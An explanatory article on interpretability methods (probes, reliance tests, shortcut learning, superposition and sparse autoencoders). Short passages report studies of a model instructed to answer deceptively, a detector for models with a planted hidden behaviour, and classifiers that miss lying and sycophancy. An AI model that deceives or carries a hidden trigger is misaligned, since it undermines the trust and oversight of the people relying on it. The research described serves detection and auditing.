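# Using internal features to find which inputs a trained model relies on

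## What it means for a model to rely on an input

A classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds can reach high accuracy without using the bird. If the training photographs show ducks and gulls on water and woodpeckers in woods, the background predicts the label just as well as the bill or the feet, and nothing in the training procedure favours the bird over the background. The classifier can then mislabel a duck photographed on a lawn. Such a background is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data, but the people who built the model did not intend it to be used. Shortcuts also occur where mistakes are more serious. For example, a chest X-ray classifier for collapsed lungs can learn to detect the drain used to treat the condition.

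Whether a property counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. Someone who wanted to sort photographs by habitat would be happy with a classifier that used the water in them. Whether a given model relies on the water is a separate question, which experiments can in principle answer.

The most direct experiment is to collect photographs of ducks on lawns, run the classifier on them and count the errors. But somebody has to suspect the background first and then find enough of these unusual photographs, which is one reason to look inside the model instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. In the case of shortcuts, researchers hope to find a recognisable trace of the water, or of something nobody had suspected,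 in the numbers inside the model, and to work out whether the output depends on it.

### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation. Each position in the list corresponds to one unit, called a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation.

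We can treat the list as a point in space. With only two neurons, the activation z = (1, 3) is a point one step along the first axis and three along the second. A direction is an arrow in that space, written as a list v with as many numbers as z and scaled so that the arrow has length one. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, we multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results, which gives the dot product, z·v. For v = (0, 1), the dot product is 3, the second neuron's number. For v = (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6, a mixture of both neurons. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which have hundreds or thousands of neurons in a layer.

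A concept here is a property of the input that a person can name, such as gender or a water background. (Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include units of information that people have no description for.) A feature is a property that the model represents internally, and most researchers take it to be a direction in the activations. Researchers usually aim to match features to concepts.

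The oldest widely used tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one labelled concept. To build a probe for water, they run the bird model on photographs with and without water, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit weights that separate the two groups, leaving the bird model unchanged. If the probe then sorts new photographs correctly, its weights give a direction along which the activations of the two groups differ. According to Barez and colleagues, work of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in model activations.

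### Encoding is not reliance

A model encodes a concept if someone can read the concept from its activations. It relies on the concept if its output would change when that concept alone changed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that screens résumés. Such a model may represent the applicant's gender, since this is hard to avoid when the text contains a first name and a list of clubs, but gender may still not affect its score. A probe that reads gender from the activations would succeed equally well on that model and on one that marked women down.

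Information that can be decoded from a brain region also doesn't always predict behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

A trained model can encode information that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using a standard set of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. They then probed models trained on these pairs for tense. For one model design, the probe was right 82.8%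 of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Much of that information came from the word embeddings, the ready-made lists of numbers that represented each word when training began. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random lists instead, the accuracy of the tense probes fell to between 61% and 64%. This was still above chance, and it barely differed between models that could have used tense and models that could not. In a final, artificial test, the models compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

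A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this for BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and removed the directions it used from the activations. They then trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Finally, they passed the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Before any removal, that layer predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible to the model in this test. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions, since removing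 that many directions might do damage regardless of which ones they were.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
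| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In tests by Elazar and colleagues, a probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did severe damage, though some of it came from how much was removed. Erasing fine-grained part of speech took out 585 directions, and removing that many random directions accounts for 38 of the 82 percentage points lost. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage, but six is too few to conclude much.

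The method erases only what a linear probe can find, and it can remove correlated properties along with the target. It also tests reliance only at a particular layer, so the result for phrases does not mean that BERT never uses them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the information.

More recent models show the same split. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activation into 16,384 component features and ranked these by how closely they lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Chance alone would give an overlap of 0.6,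 so the probe was not reading noise, but 12 is a small share. Removing 16 of the features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 random features flipped 1%. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, though the probe-only features did strongly shift the probe's own output.

The gap between what can be read from a model's internal features and what affects its output varies from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a word's broader category is linearly readable in all four models studied. The directions that encode the category also had a fair amount of control over the next word in two Llama models, but they often had little in Qwen3 14B.

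Probes can still be useful for raising an alarm, where encoding may be enough. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for language models with a planted hidden behaviour, which separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly without any account of how the behaviour worked. An auditor who wants to know what a decision depends on needs more than evidence of encoding.

### Ways to measure reliance

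To measure reliance, Fel and colleagues cut the model in two at a chosen layer. The first part, the encoder, turns the input into an activation z. The second part, the readout, turns z into a score s(z), such as the strength of the answer "waterbird". Given a direction v for the concept, they ask how the score responds when the activation changes along v and nowhere else. They list seven ways of asking this, and four are enough to show the idea:

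- **Gradient.** Take the slope of the score for a very small step along v, written ∇s(z)·v.
- **Gradient times input.** Multiply that slope by the amount of the concept already present, z·v.
- **Deletion.** Set the activation's coordinate along v to zero, leave everything else alone, and record how far the score moves.
- **Shuffling.** Replace the coordinate along v with the one from another randomly chosen example, and again record the movement.

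For the résumé screener, deletion removes the gender coordinate, while shuffling puts in the gender coordinate of another applicant. Neither should move the score.

The simplest readout is the affine function s(z) = w·z + b, which multiplies each number in the activation z by a fixed weight, adds the results and adds a constant b. In an example with z = (1, 3) and b = 0, the concept direction v = (0, 1) gives the concept a coordinate of 3.

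Suppose first that w = (2, 0). The score is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. Deleting the concept changes z to (1, 0), and the score is still 2. The activation encodes the concept in its second coordinate, but the readout gives that coordinate zero weight.

Now let w = (2, 1). The score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and deletion lowers it by 3, to 2. The gradient along v is 1, so gradient times input is also 1 × 3 = 3. If shuffling brings in a coordinate of 1 from another example, the score falls from 5 to 3.

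The four numbers differ, but each is a multiple of w·v, the weight that the readout places on the concept direction. Fel and colleagues prove that, for an affine readout and inputs that vary along v, each of their measures is zero exactly when w·v = 0. On a single example whose concept coordinate is zero, deletion gives zero whatever the weights are, so in practice people average the squared measure over many examples.

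Gradient and deletion measures can disagree when the readout is nonlinear. Suppose the score is the concept coordinate, capped at 2. At z = (1, 3), the coordinate exceeds the cap, so a small step along v doesn't change the score and the gradient is zero. Deleting the component along v, however, lowers the score from 2 to 0. The gradient misses the score's total dependence on the concept because it measures only the effect of very small changes.

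The result also depends on having the right v, and the weights of a good probe can be the wrong choice. Suppose that the first neuron carries some noise n, and the second carries the same noise plus the concept. The best probe subtracts the first neuron from the second to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (−1, 1). But when the concept changes, only the second neuron changes, so the activation moves along (0, 1). A readout with w = (1, 1) has a dot product of zero with the probe's weights, which suggests that the readout ignores the concept, yet its score rises by one whenever the concept does. Fel and colleagues therefore prefer the difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. When other properties are balanced between the two groups, this difference gives the direction in which the concept moves the activation.

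### The Waterbirds experiment

The bird classifier at the start of this section is a standard test case. The Waterbirds benchmark (2020) pastes pictures of birds onto land and water scenes, so the experimenter knows both the correct label and the shortcut for every image. In its usual form, most waterbirds appear on water, and a training method can learn from the exceptions. By 2022, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 97% on it in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*.

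That figure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handles worst. A classifier that used only the background would get every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero even if such birds were so rare that its average accuracy was excellent.

Fel and colleagues made the task harder by removing the exceptions. In their 2,066 training images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test set had 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The model was DINOv2, an image network whose final activation has 384 numbers, with a readout on top. To find the background direction without using bird labels, they placed each of 64 birds on water and on land and averaged the difference between the two activations. They then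 trained the model on the bird task with a penalty added to the usual objective. The penalty was the average square of one of the reliance measures along the background direction, so it fell as the score became less sensitive to changes in that direction. Training also changed the encoder, which could start representing the background along a different direction that the penalty didn't cover. They therefore recomputed the direction from the same image pairs every 100 training steps.

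With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. That is far above zero, so the model was using the bird to some extent, as well as the background. With the penalties, worst-group accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%.

Fel and colleagues checked whether a probe using the original background direction could still read the background afterwards. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the probe scored close to 1.0 under three of the penalties, including the plain gradient. In those cases, the model had largely stopped relying on the background but still encoded it. Under the most accurate penalties, the probe's score fell towards chance, so a good worst-group score alone does not show whether the model still encodes the background.

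Fel and colleagues separated the two more cleanly in a simpler version of the experiment, where they froze the encoder and trained only the readout. The activations were identical before and after training, so the background remained exactly as readable. Worst-group accuracy still exceeded 94% under all seven penalties. A probe on those activations would have given the same result whether the model depended on the background or hardly used it.

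The frozen version also shows how much the choice of direction matters. When Fel and colleagues applied the gradient-times-input penalty along the direction that best separates water from land, which an ideal probe would find, worst-group accuracy was only about 61% to 63%.

The experiment shows that reliance can be measured and is distinct from encoding, and that reducing the measured reliance changes the model's errors as expected. It does not provide a method for discovering shortcuts, because someone had to know beforehand that the background was the problem and produce 64 birds on two backgrounds each.

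### When the labels cannot decide

When two concepts fit the training data equally well, a model may learn to use the one its trainer did not intend. In one experiment, the experimenter fine-tuned (that is, trained further) Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish computer code from prose. All the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English, so language separated the training examples as well as the intended concept did. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the classifier sorted them by language.

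The same experiment was then extended to 37 properties of text, including capital letters, hedging, emotional tone and lying, which were tested against each other in 663 pairs. The fine-tuned classifier consistently follows some properties over others. Each property can be given a single strength rating, like a chess rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts which property the classifier will follow in 92% of pairs not used to set the ratings. Language is near the top. Lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) are near the bottom, which is a problem for anyone training a lie detector. In one case where lying competed with emotional tone, the classifier labeled a flatly worded passage "not emotional" with high confidence, although every sentence in it was false.

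When properties compete, a probe tends to rely on the one that moves the average activation further. This link is much weaker for the fine-tuned model, and the two sets of ratings agree only partly, with a rank correlation of 0.63. A property can therefore stand out in the activations without being the one the trained model uses. The experimenter, who left most of the coding to AI systems, thought it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions was wrong, and put the chance that the overall story was right at around 80%.

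In this case, the missing combinations were easy to write, and testing the model on them was enough to expose the shortcut. An audit of internal features is meant for cases where nobody knows which combinations are missing.

### What an audit has to establish

Suppose an auditor finds a feature inside a classifier and wants to conclude that the model relies on water in the background. The conclusion depends on three links, each of which can fail while the others hold.

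To link the input to the feature, the auditor has to show that the water in the photograph activates the feature, and not something that usually appears with water, such as a flat horizon or a blue cast. Pairs of images like those of the 64 birds on two backgrounds are good evidence, because only the background differs. Photographs that happen to activate the feature are weaker evidence, because they differ in many ways at once.

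Another link runs from the feature to the output. A probe does not test this link, and the experiments on BERT and Gemma show how often it is missing. To test it, researchers delete or replace the feature and compare the change in the score with the effect of a random change of the same size. This is manageable for one feature, but with many thousands, researchers usually estimate the effects first and test only the most promising candidates.

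The last link is between the feature and a correct name, and it is easy to take for granted, particularly when the auditor chose the name beforehand. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how misleading a name can be. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, a common image network. For each object, they then trained a second probe, using as positive examples pictures that the first probe had wrongly marked as containing the object. The second horse probe, for example, had no pictures of horses among its positive examples. On new images, averaged over all 148 objects, the second probes detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for guessing.

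Things that merely accompany the object were therefore enough to achieve most of the ordinary probes' performance. The directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical), compared with 0.44 for the probes for a sink and a toilet, which share a room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether a direction represents the concept in its label. If an auditor deletes a direction called "horse" and the score falls, this shows that the model relies on whatever the direction represents, which may well be the paddock rather than the horse.

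## Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A probe requires the auditor to choose a concept in advance. To avoid this, the auditor could collect the inputs that activate each of the model's neurons most strongly, name the neuron after what those inputs have in common, and then test which neurons affect the output. This works well if each neuron responds to one thing. A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that appear unrelated, so no single name fits it.

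The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it as strongly as possible showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that cats and cars share.

Language models have similar neurons. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a small one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). According to the blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in another small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

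Such neurons also make it hard to follow a computation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the connection between them could stand for 25 different relationships.

### Mixed neurons, spread-out concepts and superposition

Calling a neuron polysemantic describes what it responds to but doesn't explain why. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them along overlapping directions. If a layer with 512 neurons stores 513 features, at least two features must share a neuron, so superposition would explain why polysemantic neurons exist. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and a concept can be spread over many neurons without either polysemanticity or superposition.

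Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only water, along the direction (0.707, 0.707). Water is spread over both neurons, but neither is polysemantic, because both respond only to water.

A second feature, fur, lies along (−0.707, 0.707). Both neurons respond to water and to fur, so both are polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the layer holds two features in two neurons without overlap. Reading the activation along the water direction gives the amount of water, however much fur there is.

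A third feature would introduce superposition, since a plane can't contain a third direction perpendicular to the other two. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition as overlap between feature directions, provided that some procedure can still recover the features. The definition doesn't depend on what individual neurons respond to.

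Olah and colleagues had come to suspect superposition by following a car detector through InceptionV1. In one layer, a single neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of an image region and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else, Olah and colleagues suggested that it mixes them with dogs to save neurons for other uses, and that this does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

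Superposition became the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, but researchers soon proposed other causes. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most individual neurons are understandable.

### Why overlapping storage can pay

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked whether ordinary training would produce this kind of storage. Their account has three premises. First, features are directions, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Second, most features are rarely active. For example, few sentences mention any particular person, and few photographs contain a dog's snout. Third, the network can tolerate some interference, which is the contribution from other features when an activation is read along one feature's direction.

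Interference can be small when a layer is large. A space with n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

The toy model is a small network that compresses a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … into a shorter activation z and then estimates the original list from z. Each feature i has a direction vᵢ, and z = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …. To estimate fᵢ, the model takes the dot product z·vᵢ, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the squared differences between the original and estimated strengths, with more weight on more important features. In the training data, each feature is absent with a chosen probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

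The smallest interesting case has two features and one neuron. The model can store the features in opposite directions, +1 and −1. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the activation is 1 and the two readings are 1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If only the second is on, the outputs after the ReLU are 0 and 1. The model therefore recovers either feature exactly when it is on alone. If both are on at strength 1, they cancel, so the activation and both outputs are 0, the same as when neither feature is on.

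Whether it is worthwhile for two features to share a neuron depends on how often both are on. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are either fully on or off, each on with probability p, independently of the other. A model that gives the neuron to one feature and always reads the other as absent has an expected error of p. A model that stores both has an expected error of 2p², because it gets both wrong when they occur together. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the error from dropping a feature tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, and the error from sharing a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 0.0002. Sharing has the larger error when p is above 0.5.

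The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that a linear reading of this neuron explains at most half the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. Linear probes have the same limitation, so a poor probe score doesn't prove a feature is missing from the activations.

Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements. In one experiment, they trained a model with two neurons to represent five features of varying importance. When all the features were always present, the model stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The same model without the ReLU never benefits from storing more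 features than it has neurons.

These networks are tiny, and their only task is to reproduce inputs that the experimenters built from features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of the results carry over to real networks.

### Three features in two neurons

Triangles also appeared in the trained toy models, and they make a good worked example. Take three directions at 120 degrees to one another: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). The dot product of any two is −0.5. The activation is

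z = (f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃, 0.866f₂ − 0.866f₃).

The first neuron mixes all three features. If its activation is 0.5, feature 1 might be on at half strength, or features 1 and 2 might both be on at full strength. The table shows the values we get by reading each feature along its own direction.

| Features on, at strength 1 | Activation | Dot products with v₁, v₂, v₃ | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
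| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is on, its reading is exact. When features 1 and 2 are both on at full strength, each has a reading of 0.5, so an auditor who expected a reading near 1 might decide that neither was clearly present. If at most two features can be on, however, only this combination produces the activation (0.5, 0.866), so a procedure that searched for the smallest set of features that fits would find both. When all three features are on equally, no procedure can distinguish that input from one with no features on.

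If each of the three features is on 10% of the time, independently of the others, the triangular arrangement has an expected squared error of about 0.017, compared with 0.1 for a layer that stores two features perfectly and drops the third. If each feature is on half the time, the triangular arrangement has an error of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for dropping a feature, so dropping one is better.

Suppose that these features are webbed feet, an overcast sky and trees in the background, in that order, and that a bird classifier computes its waterbird score from this layer as s = 0.866z₁ + 0.5z₂. An auditor looks up the photographs that activate each neuron most and finds webbed feet for the first neuron and overcast skies for the second. Both neurons raise the score, so the auditor reports that the classifier relies on webbed feet, a legitimate cue, but also on the weather, which it should ignore.

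The auditor is wrong about the weather. An overcast sky on its own gives the activation (−0.5, 0.866), and the score is −0.433 + 0.433 = 0, the same as for an empty photograph. The sky affects both neurons, but its effects on the score cancel. An ablation would make the mistake look more convincing, because setting the second neuron to zero on this photograph lowers the score from 0 to −0.433, as if the sky had been raising it.

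The auditor has also missed the trees. They give the activation (−0.5, −0.866) and a score of −0.866, so the classifier uses a wooded background as evidence against a waterbird. The audit was meant to find this kind of shortcut, but because they lower both neurons' activations, trees never appear among the photographs that activate either neuron most. In layers whose neurons can't go below zero, a feature can be missed in a similar way if it activates many neurons weakly and none strongly.

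An auditor who knew the three directions would have avoided both errors. The score's weights are w = (0.866, 0.5), and their dot products with the three directions are 0.866, 0 and −0.866, which are the correct effects of feet, sky and trees. Finding the directions is the hard part, and researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to do it. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a large set.

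### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron isn't enough to show superposition, because it can have several other causes. The simplest is rotation, as in the example of water and fur. Elhage and colleagues point out that some layers pass their activations on through purely linear steps. One could rotate all the activations in such a layer and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the output, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with neurons. A step that acts on each neuron separately, such as a ReLU, makes training more likely to align them. If rotation were the only cause, an auditor would need new axes, but no more of them than there are neurons.

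Polysemanticity can also arise by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that it can appear even when a network has more than enough neurons for every feature, which the paper calls incidental polysemanticity. Because training starts from random weights, a neuron may by chance respond slightly to two features at first. Noise in the neurons or regularization (an extra training penalty, here one that favours having few neurons active) can then strengthen the overlap. This presumably happens most readily with features that rarely occur together, since sharing a neuron then does little harm. The paper presents this process as a second cause of polysemanticity that can operate alongside superposition.

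Bricken and colleagues describe another way that polysemantic neurons can arise, from the training objective of language models. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which calls for a different next word. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. If the neuron detects only A, the model is certain when A is present and has to guess among three words otherwise, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects A or B, the model always narrows the choice to two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though the model isn't storing features in overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to build language models whose neurons each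 respond to one feature by keeping most neurons inactive, and they trained some models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Features can also share dimensions because they are related. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give the days of the week as an example. A model may place the days in a common plane because their order and cycle matter. The overlap between Monday and Tuesday is then useful information, and splitting the days into seven unrelated features would lose it. Marine biology and abstract algebra, by contrast, might share dimensions only because they almost never come up in the same text.

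Some of the evidence may be an artifact of how people examine neurons. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who collected the inputs with the highest activations along random directions and found coherent patterns about as often as for real neurons. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence about how a network stores information.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network. Their relative contributions matter for auditing because only superposition requires searching for more directions than there are neurons.

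### Measuring superposition

If the feature directions are known, superposition is easy to measure. Elhage and colleagues calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of length one, they square a feature's dot product with every feature direction, including its own, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1. Each feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each of three features arranged in an equilateral triangle gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so together they use two dimensions. In a toy model with 400 features and 30 neurons, the values clustered at a few such fractions as the features became rarer.

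This fraction describes only geometry, but overlapping features are useful only if something can read them. Shi and colleagues propose counting the features that a given kind of reader can recover to a chosen accuracy, then dividing by the number of neurons. For two rare features stored as opposites in one neuron, the result is 2 for a reader with a ReLU and 0 for a linear reader held to high accuracy. A claim about how much superposition a layer has therefore depends on the reader.

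Ivanov and colleagues measure how features group together. In their illustration, a model stores rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as opposites along a third axis. The five features share three dimensions, but rock, paper and scissors never interfere with heads and tails. Their method recovers such groups from the weights, and most of their results so far concern the toy model.

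In a real network, nobody knows the directions beforehand. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, whose units are called latents. They run many inputs through it and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation. They then compute the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and take eᴴ as the number of "effective features". More than one effective feature per neuron counts as superposition. Four latents with equal shares count as 4 effective features, or 2 per neuron in a two-neuron layer. If one latent has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, the count is only about 1.2.

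To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons. The estimates from the autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights. Absolute counts are much less reliable. When the penalty on active latents was too weak, the count kept growing as the autoencoder got larger. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another. They recommend using the measure to compare networks analysed in the same way.

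Earlier work had found that dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, makes neurons more polysemantic because the network has to keep copies of a feature in several places. In small networks trained on a logic task, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. They attribute this to the copies taking up space, which leaves room for fewer features. If that is right, a network's neurons can become more polysemantic while its superposition decreases.

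Bereska and colleagues also looked for superposition in small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that reverse or sort short sequences. As they compressed these networks, the number of effective features rose to about one per neuron and went no higher, and with further compression the networks stopped working. They think this is because these tasks need the same features on nearly every input, so overlapping storage would cause constant errors.

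## How a sparse dictionary is trained and its features named

To learn a layer's feature directions from its activations, researchers look for a large set of directions, called a dictionary, that can rebuild any activation the model produces using only a few directions at a time. Each direction is called an atom.

The method comes from vision research in the 1990s, when the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field were looking for an efficient way to describe photographs of natural scenes. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* gives their model as an equation in which an image is a weighted sum of basis functions (patterns of light and dark, which serve as the atoms), with different weights for each image. Their algorithm learned the patterns and the weights together, while requiring most weights to be close to zero. The learned patterns were small, tilted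 stripes, much like those that activate simple cells in the brain's primary visual cortex. Nobody had built these stripes into the algorithm, so the result suggested that requiring sparsity can reveal meaningful parts of an image.

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field paid particular attention to dictionaries with more atoms than the input has dimensions. Superposition requires such a dictionary, but the dictionary can then rebuild the same input in many ways. In the triangular example, the atoms v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866) add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths changes nothing. Strengths of (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2) all produce the activation (0.5, 0.866). A preference for few, small nonzero strengths selects (1, 1, 0), which is the right answer if features are rare. With this preference,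 the right strength for one atom depends on which other atoms are in use, so the strengths are no longer a weighted sum of the input.

### The sparse autoencoder step by step

Sparse coding solves a small search problem for every new input, and a dictionary for a language model may need billions of inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that replaces the search with one quick calculation. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron layer of their small language model.

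The autoencoder splits each activation z (most papers write x) as follows:

z = f₁(z)v₁ + f₂(z)v₂ + … + b + error

Here vᵢ is the atom of latent i, a direction of length one, and fᵢ(z) is the latent's activation, which is never negative. The latent fires when fᵢ(z) is above zero. The list b is the same for every input and represents what the activations have in common. The error is whatever the other terms leave out.

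Training goes like this:

1. Researchers run the model on a large collection of text or images and record the activations at one layer. A language model produces one activation per token (a word or piece of a word). The model itself does not change.
2. For each latent, the encoder subtracts b from the activation, takes the dot product with that latent's own list of encoder weights, and adds a constant.
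3. A ReLU turns negative results into zero, which leaves fᵢ(z).
4. The decoder multiplies each atom by its latent's activation and adds up the results, plus b. This gives the rebuilt activation ẑ.
5. An optimiser adjusts the encoder weights, the atoms and the constants to lower the average loss, ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f₁(z) + f₂(z) + …).

The first part of the loss is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between z and ẑ. The second is the L1 penalty, whose weight, λ, researchers choose. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with enough latents could rebuild every activation perfectly by copying the neurons. The atoms must have length one, because training could otherwise halve every latent's activation and double its atom's length, which would reduce the penalty without changing which latents fire.

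Training uses no concept labels, so an audit can find a shortcut that nobody suspected. The loss also doesn't include the model's output, so it doesn't favor directions the model uses over directions that are merely present, and researchers have to test reliance separately. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check on the latent.

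### A good dictionary with a poor encoder

Suppose training has found exactly the right atoms for webbed feet, sky and trees, and each latent's encoder weights equal its atom. The encoder takes the activation's dot product with each of the three atoms, keeps the two largest and sets any negative ones to zero. For a photograph with only webbed feet, the decoder returns the activation exactly.

When webbed feet and an overcast sky are both present at full strength, the activation is v₁ + v₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which has a dot product of 0.5 with both v₁ and v₂. The encoder therefore activates the right two latents, but at 0.5 instead of 1. The decoder returns 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ = (0.25, 0.433), which is half of the original activation. With both latents at 1, the same dictionary would reconstruct the activation exactly.

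The waterbird score for this photograph, 0.866z₁ + 0.5z₂, is 0.866, and all of it is due to the feet. With the latent for feet at 0.5, an auditor would attribute only 0.433 to the feet and the remaining 0.433 to reconstruction error.

Better encoder weights can't repair this completely. Latent 1 should have an activation of 1 whenever webbed feet are present at full strength, whether alone, with sky or with trees. Those three cases are the points (1, 0), (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866). But if a weighted sum plus a constant equals 1 at three points that are not all on one line, it equals 1 everywhere in the plane. Latent 1 would then fire even on photographs that contain only sky.

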